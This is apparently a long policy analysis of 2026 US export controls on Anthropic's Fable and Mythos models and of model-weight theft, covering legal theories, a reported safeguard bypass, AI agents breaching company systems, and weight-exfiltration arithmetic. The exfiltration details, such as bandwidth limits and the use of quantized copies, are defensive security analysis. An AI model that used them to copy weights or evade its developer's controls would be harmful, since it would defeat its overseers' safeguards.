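2. Anyone who uses the model over the internet receives a "release" of that technology.
3. A release to a foreign national is an export, even inside the United States.
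4. The risk that a hostile military-intelligence service will benefit is high enough to justify requiring a licence for every such export.

The deemed-export rule supports the claim about foreign nationals if there has been a release. The other claims are harder to defend. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name any item that the models were required to develop, produce or use. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

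The worldwide ban does not fit easily with a provision about military intelligence in a few countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But Commerce would have had to argue that it could not keep out Chinese intelligence officers without also excluding ordinary users such as Canadian programmers.

The controls also had a procedural problem. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.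 He was speaking about "is informed" letters in general. His answer may be a good one for section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could use section 4817 without following the process Congress attached to it.

### Does a user receive the model?

The best objection to the theory is that the model stays on the developer's servers and customers receive only its answers, which do not teach them how to build the model.

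BIS's own statements support the objection. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release either, because neither reveals the technology. In the older opinions, BIS also said that its regulations did not cover remote computing, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

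Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter was “so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all,” Gizmodo reported. If he was right, Anthropic could have left Fable running for its customers and only kept the weights from its foreign staff. But Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and few companies would risk relying on that reading on a Friday evening.

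Anthropic had two further defences. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable plausibly fell under an exception for widely disseminated software. The argument seems weak, because Anthropic had given many people access to Fable but had never let them copy it. Free speech might be a better defence, since American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on “very shaky legal ground,” and mentioned both the free speech question and the use of old powers on a new kind of product.

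### Arguments for the government's authority

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he found the legal framework at least plausible and separated three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The law applies most easily to the weights, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers.

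The government has a more promising argument if it treats Fable's answers as the export. If a foreign user asks Fable how to operate intrusion software that is on the control list, Fable's explanation may itself be technology, because it is information required to use a controlled item. The user has plainly received that explanation, so under this theory it does not matter whether the user has also received the model.

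But nearly all of Fable's answers are unrelated to controlled items. To justify stopping all of them, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The ban's legality would then depend on a technical question that Anthropic and the government disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

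Commerce could also have relied on distillation, by arguing that selling a laboratory millions of answers amounts to releasing the technology bit by bit. Harvard Law Review counters by analogy that BIS excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The distillation argument is also much stronger against a customer with thousands of coordinated accounts than against one who asks ten questions a day.

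The government would have had a practical advantage in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a customer would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, although the gap between a few named countries and the whole world might have troubled them.

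### Classifying the model instead

Commerce could have put the models on the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category called 0Y521, where BIS can place a new technology before deciding on a permanent classification. BIS used it in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. For the models, BIS could have published a description of the hacking abilities that concerned it, and any developer whose model matched would have needed a licence.

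Classification would have treated Anthropic's competitors the same way and told them what to expect. It would also have taken longer, and the description would have been difficult to write because there is no agreed test for when a model becomes too dangerous to export. Classification would not have settled the main legal question either. The H100 has been on the control list since 2022, yet BIS still took the view that renting one over the internet was not an export of the chip, and a classified model would have raised the same problem.

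Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services, including services to Russia. But they are subject to the "informational materials" exception that complicates any attempt to ban K3, and Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review considers this route even shakier than the one Commerce chose.

### Security or retaliation?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic repaired the flaw. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness".

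Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had given no earlier sign of concern about exporting Fable. That claim is compatible with Sacks's account, because a company given 90 minutes to solve a newly reported problem may well refuse to withdraw its main product.

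Many people suspected that the export controls were revenge for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had responded to that refusal by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the Pentagon's designation, writing that national security “is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics” (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Her ruling concerned another department's decision, but it makes the suspicion about Commerce more reasonable.

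Some officials had security worries before Amazon's report. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions another report, based on a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

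Kessler told Congress that the decision “wasn't based on a phone call” and that officials had evaluated the risks of distributing the model. The government has not published that evaluation. It lifted the controls within three weeks and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at about the same time, which suggests that it did not simply want to ruin Anthropic. Hostility towards the company may still have reduced the time and information officials gave it, though the public evidence does not establish by how much.

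Hoefer identifies a disagreement that would remain even if everyone trusted the government's motives. Anthropic's defence assumes that officials should restrict a model only if it lets an attacker do something new. On that view, banning Fable for something GPT-5.5 can also do achieves very little. The alternative is to restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not others have it. This is easier to administer, and a government that waits for proof of something new may act too late. But nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call dangerous, so the approach needs a published threshold to keep it from covering all of them.

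### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that BIS also revised its assessment of the risk that the models would be diverted. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter does not define a breach or offer Anthropic a hearing or an appeal.

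In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials access before release to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards. It also promised to set aside computing power for government research and to share its reports on misuse before publishing them. The company says it has trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If they did rate the old safeguards that highly, the original ban is harder to justify.

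The new classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during routine programming. Fable passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale could give officials something to discuss before they impose an export control, although developers would be helping to write the standard the government uses to judge them.

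### Who lost access

The ban affected American users as much as foreign ones, at least at first. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of the 84 days between its release and its replacement by Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could use a weaker one. Security teams probably suffered more. Over 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. They worried, among other things, that defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws while attackers could keep using other models.

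Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells software for drafting and managing legal cases, was building Fable into its products when the model became unavailable. It employs developers in Canada, who would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable available to Americans (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). A company with staff in several countries cannot easily build a product on a model that only some of them are allowed to use.

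Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, found that many contracts did not cover a government shutdown of a model. Providers often refund customers for outages of a few hours, and customers can sometimes end the contract after a very long one, but this 18-day outage fell between the two. The firm advises customers to agree in advance who pays if the government shuts a model down, and to have another model ready.

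Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's models for two weeks. Rozenshtein pointed out that they might have included some of the people who could have repaired the safeguards. A permanent rule of this kind would do more damage, since American AI companies hire heavily from abroad and researchers cannot do much research on the latest model without access to it.

Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing waited longer than American ones to regain access. The exemption of 26 June covered American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to bring back its international partners. Foreign governments, which had been asking for Mythos since April to repair their own systems, now knew that the US government could withdraw access in an evening.

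### Reactions abroad and among developers

The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". At the G7 summit in France five days after the ban, Amodei sat beside President Macron and urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The episode gave other governments, even those that trusted Anthropic, a reason to want models that they could run themselves and that American officials could not switch off, including Chinese open-weight ones.

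OpenAI was more cautious with its next release. On 26 June, at the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system that lets developers give officials up to 30 days of access before a release, and had expressly rejected compulsory licensing. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had “tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models” if they did not follow the order. After the controls on Fable, developers are unlikely to regard the system as entirely voluntary.

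### No court or statute has settled it

Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no judge ruled on either argument. Another customer could bring the same case if Commerce sent another letter, but any short ban may end before a court decides.

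BIS did not resolve the matter in its November 2026 rule either. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists controls the use of models. BIS has dropped its only published control on models themselves, the unused classification for weights, but Kessler maintains that the agency can restrict access to a model by private letter.

The Remote Access Security Act would help the government most. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring (2026)), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of chips in data centres, but it covers remote access to any item under the export regulations, which could include a model. BIS would no longer need to argue that a user had received the model, but it would still have to show that the model was subject to the regulations.

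### Narrower ways to limit access

Commerce chose a test that Anthropic had no way to apply. An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is but reveals nothing about citizenship. An American driving licence does not prove citizenship either, and a foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident. Suppose 100 million users had to prove their status, software could settle 95% of the cases, and a person needed five minutes for each of the rest:

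5,000,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 417,000 hours

A thousand reviewers working 40 hours a week would have needed more than ten weeks. Even then, Anthropic would have had to rely on business customers to check their own staff, because hundreds of people may use a model through one company account.

| Tool | What the developer checks | Who loses access | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality ban | Every user's citizenship or residence status | All foreigners, and in June 2026 everyone | Foreigners can borrow an American's account |
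| Regional limit | Location and company ownership | People and companies in the named countries | Resellers pass requests through other countries |
| Verified users | Identity, and sometimes the purpose of the work | People who cannot or will not identify themselves | Fraudsters use false or borrowed identities |
| Staged release | Membership of the first group | Everyone else, for a few weeks | Some flaws appear only once millions use the model |
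| Trusted-partner list | Each organisation and its security | Everyone not on the list | A partner can leak access or get on the list through influence |

Restricting access only in the countries named in section 744.22 would have matched the law much better than a worldwide ban. It would have changed little in practice, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to China and Chinese customers get around the refusal through resellers. But a legal requirement would at least have given Anthropic a stronger reason to pursue those resellers, without cutting off customers in countries such as Canada.

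Verifying users is more useful if it applies only to the functions that cause concern. Anthropic could let anyone use Fable for essays and ordinary programming, and ask for identification only from people who want help finding software flaws. Far fewer people would have to show documents. But this depends on a filter that can recognise hacking requests, and Amazon's report had cast doubt on that ability.

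Staged release helps with that problem because a small group can look for bypasses before the public depends on the model. If officials had discovered Amazon's technique in May, Anthropic could have fixed it without cutting off anyone's access. Thirty days is a long time for a model that will be replaced in 84 days, although developers can do some of the testing while they finish other work. The firms that get early access also gain an advantage over competitors, so it matters who chooses them.

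Trusted-partner lists suit a model whose full abilities are too dangerous for general release. Anthropic still divides its products this way. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Lutnick's exemption of 26 June also relied on trust in the organisation, letting a listed partner's foreign employees use Mythos without individual licences.

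The dispute over the 50 extra names shows that such a list needs a procedure for additions. Anthropic and the government had agreed on who was on it, but evidently not on how to add anyone. A rule that gave officials a fixed number of days to object to a new partner, and required them to give reasons, would have protected both sides. It would also have given smaller companies and allied governments a way to apply, which they lack when the list is an annex to a private letter.

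## Theft of model weights and trade secrets

Limits on who may use a model don't stop someone from copying the developer's files. In the best-documented theft from an American AI company, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took thousands of pages about Google's AI supercomputers while preparing to start a company in China.

### The Linwei Ding case

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The documents described technology for training AI models: Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors like Nvidia's, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The prosecutors do not list any model weights among the stolen material.

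During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese company, and then founded his own, Zhisuan (Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026)). He pitched investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, days before he left the company. Google detected and reported the theft, but evidently not while Ding was uploading the files, since he kept his job for another eight months.

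Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. On 29 January 2026 a jury found him guilty on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

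In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions and upheld the other seven (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The prosecution had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, where he wrote about helping China reach an international level in computing. Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had “developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government” (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). He also called the theft “ad hoc, disorganized and feeble” (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

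Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

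The State Department then sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had taken a stake in Zhisuan) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions “egregious.” Their wording matches the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and does not require proof that a thief meant to help a foreign government. The sanctions may well deter more people than the sentence did, because investors who back a company like Zhisuan now risk being sanctioned too.

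### Copying a model and stealing one

Someone who stole Claude's weights would get something quite different from Ding's documents or a distiller's collection of answers.

| | Distillation | Stolen designs | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The model's answers | Knowledge of how to build chips, data centres or models | The model itself |
| How exact the copy is | Approximate, and better in some subjects than others | There is no copy until someone builds one | Exact |
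| What the taker still needs | A model to train, and chips to train and run it | Engineers, equipment and usually a lot of money | Chips and software to run it |

A thief with the weights could also distil the model better than any customer can, because the thief would see its token probabilities and its hidden chain of thought.

Running the stolen model would take little hardware. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold one terabyte of weights and serve a few users. Sellers in mainland China ask over $800,000 for one, which an intelligence agency could afford. Serving millions of customers, however, would take many thousands of chips. American chip controls would therefore limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but would not stop a small team from using it to find software flaws.

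The stolen copy would also become outdated. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, and a thief with only the weights would lack the training data and methods behind the next version. To a company trying to keep up over several years, designs and research ideas may be worth more than any single set of weights.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No company or government has publicly reported the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The nearest public cases are leaks of two models that their developers had already shared, neither of which was the best of its time. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online shortly after Meta began giving its weights to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

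The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a company may not notice a theft and has commercial reasons not to disclose it. Disclosure laws also leave gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state, but it covers unauthorised copying of weights only if the copying results in death or injury.

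On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

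OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). A microphone could not have captured weights. But executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, so recordings could have revealed knowledge that would remain useful beyond a single model. The complaint does not explain why Alfozan allegedly wanted the recordings.

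*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed that they had reached some data but said that model weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude were not affected. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to a news summary (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*).

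If Anthropic's account is right, the barrier between its office software and its models held, but Cathedral's agents may not have tested it. The data they reached included pay details and internal messages. A spy could use this to work out which employees have valuable access and might need money.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing these risks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They described 38 general ways an attacker might obtain weights and defined five security levels, each based on the class of attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

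| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
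| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scheme rates a company's security by which attackers it can keep out, which is more useful than simply calling the company secure or insecure. Ding would fall under SL3 because he was an insider, although he had far fewer resources than a criminal group. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

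The levels are less precise than they appear in the table. Nobody can run a billion-dollar attack to test a defence, so a claim to have reached SL4 would rest largely on expert judgement. AI can also reduce the resources an attacker needs. If agents can do in 12 hours what once took a skilled team weeks, a company's security can fall by a level even though its defences haven't changed.

### What developers claim

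In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. Anthropic does not claim that it would stop a state that specifically targets the company.

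Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also changed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights, as Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, pointed out. This exception could be minor or large, depending on how many people have such access. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a company that meets Anthropic's standard has not necessarily reached SL3.

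Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry and do not show which level Google has reached. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security by restricting which staff could discuss sensitive projects, adding fingerprint checks and blocking any internet connection not expressly approved.

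Outsiders have mostly doubted that these measures would stop a state. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, concluded in April 2025 that every leading AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage. It relied heavily on interviews with unnamed sources, so readers cannot check much of its evidence. But the developers largely agree that they are vulnerable to states. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's finding about SL5 and gave that level of security as an example of something no company could achieve alone.

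None of these companies has published a full independent audit of how it protects its weights. A detailed audit would help attackers, which is a reasonable excuse, but a trusted reviewer could publish the level of security each company has reached without the details. Until one does, customers and governments have to rely mainly on the companies' own descriptions.

### Limiting outgoing data

One of Anthropic's controls takes advantage of the size of the weights. A customer's answer is a few kilobytes of text, while a leading model can fill a terabyte or more. If the company limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights, it can still send answers but a thief needs a long time to copy the model. At 100 megabits per second, a fairly ordinary home connection, one terabyte takes most of a day:

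1 trillion bytes × 8 = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

At 10 gigabits per second, the same copy would take about 13 minutes. The slower limit gives defenders time to notice the transfer and stop it. If they stopped it after two hours, the thief would have about 9% of the file, which would be almost useless because the model needs all its layers to work.

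The limit need not inconvenience customers who want text. A token averages about four characters, or 32 bits. If 50,000 customers each receive 50 tokens per second, the total is:

50,000 × 50 × 32 = 80 million bits per second

Images, video and network overhead would need more capacity, so a real limit would have to be somewhat looser or apply separately to each service.

Legitimate transfers of the weights are a bigger problem. Researchers save many versions of a model during training, and the company has to send finished models to every data centre that serves customers. These transfers need a faster route, which needs its own approvals and monitoring. A thief might also accept a slightly worse copy. If the weights use 16 bits each, a 4-bit version would take a quarter of the time to transfer, or about five and a half hours. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device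 out of the building, so the company also needs guards, encryption and rules about who can enter. The extra hours help only if somebody is watching the traffic at night and at weekends.

### The rise and repeal of 4E091

In January 2025, the US government tried to use export law to protect model weights. As part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold in 90 days would take about 32,500 H200s at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

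Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception unless the destination was under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, and BIS planned strict security conditions for storing leading American models overseas. Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the rule also included a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

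BIS exempted open-weight models from its control on model weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The second exemption made sense because controlling a model achieves little when a better one is free. But it meant that foreign developers could narrow the control by releasing stronger open models. If officials had accepted Moonshot's tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026, they might have had to exempt the weights of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

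They never had to decide, because BIS stopped enforcing the rule before companies had to comply. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

The general export rules still govern a lawful transfer of weights, though they normally don't cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. A developer needs a licence to send unpublished weights to an organisation on the Entity List, to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to someone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. Otherwise, Anthropic could apparently copy Claude to a data centre in Norway without a licence. It might also be able to sell the weights to an ordinary Chinese company, although BIS could stop the sale with a private letter like the one it sent about Fable and Mythos. BIS can also attach conditions to chip licences, as it did for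 weights trained on licensed H200s.

The repeal probably makes little difference to theft, because licensing rules do not stop thieves. It also makes little difference to sales, since companies with leading closed models do not want to sell their most valuable property. The main loss is the security conditions, which would have given BIS a published standard for American models stored abroad. BIS now leaves most of that security to the companies and to the terms the US government negotiates with particular countries.

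### Slower research

Strict security slows researchers down, because they need to run, change and compare models every day. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes of an eight-hour day to approvals and restricted networks, their company loses the equivalent of about 31 full-time employees. That 3% loss is worth accepting to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It is harder to count the experiments that researchers never try because getting access is too much trouble. Some of those would be safety research, which often requires looking inside the model.

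A company that pays these costs alone may fall behind less careful rivals, while the whole country benefits if a hostile state fails to get the weights. Developers therefore have reason to spend less on security than would be best for the United States. A common standard would help, as would government money for the defences that only SL4 and SL5 require.

### Screening foreign staff

American AI companies would lose many of their best people if they kept foreigners away from sensitive work, as they may be tempted to do because Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi. Some of those people might go to work for Chinese competitors. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had taken it in the United States. Some of those with Chinese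 degrees have since become American citizens, and a rule against foreigners would not exclude them.

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against many academics. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it encouraged suspicion of people with Chinese ties. American law restricts hiring decisions based on nationality or citizenship, even when an employer cites export controls. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

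Background checks still make sense for people who can copy weights, whatever their nationality. Undisclosed work for another company, like Ding's, and large uploads to a personal account are much better warning signs than nationality. Limits on access also help, and preventing employees from copying a model alone does little to hinder honest ones. At OpenAI, something as simple as a security camera might have helped, since according to Tucker the conference room had none when someone planted the device.

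### Weights in foreign data centres

Companies that want to use the large new data centres in the Gulf will have to keep weights there. A local employee could steal them, and the host government could enter the building or order the operator to cooperate. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit. Newer chips can also keep them encrypted until they are inside the processor, but someone who controls the building has time and physical access to look for weaknesses.

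A developer could avoid the risk by serving foreign customers from the United States. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from the data centres of northern Virginia, so the delay through optical fibre would be at least:

2 × 11,000 ÷ 200 = 110 milliseconds

Most chatbot users would hardly notice the delay, because the model takes longer than that to start answering. Speed is therefore a weak reason to keep weights in the Gulf. The stronger reasons are electricity, which is hard to get quickly in the United States, and customers such as governments and banks that want their data to stay in their own country.

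A developer could keep its most capable model at home and send only weaker ones abroad. That would suit a bank that wants help with paperwork, but it would be less attractive to a government that had paid for a huge data centre and expected to run the best models there. It also wouldn't work for a leading model trained at the foreign site, because the weights would already be abroad.
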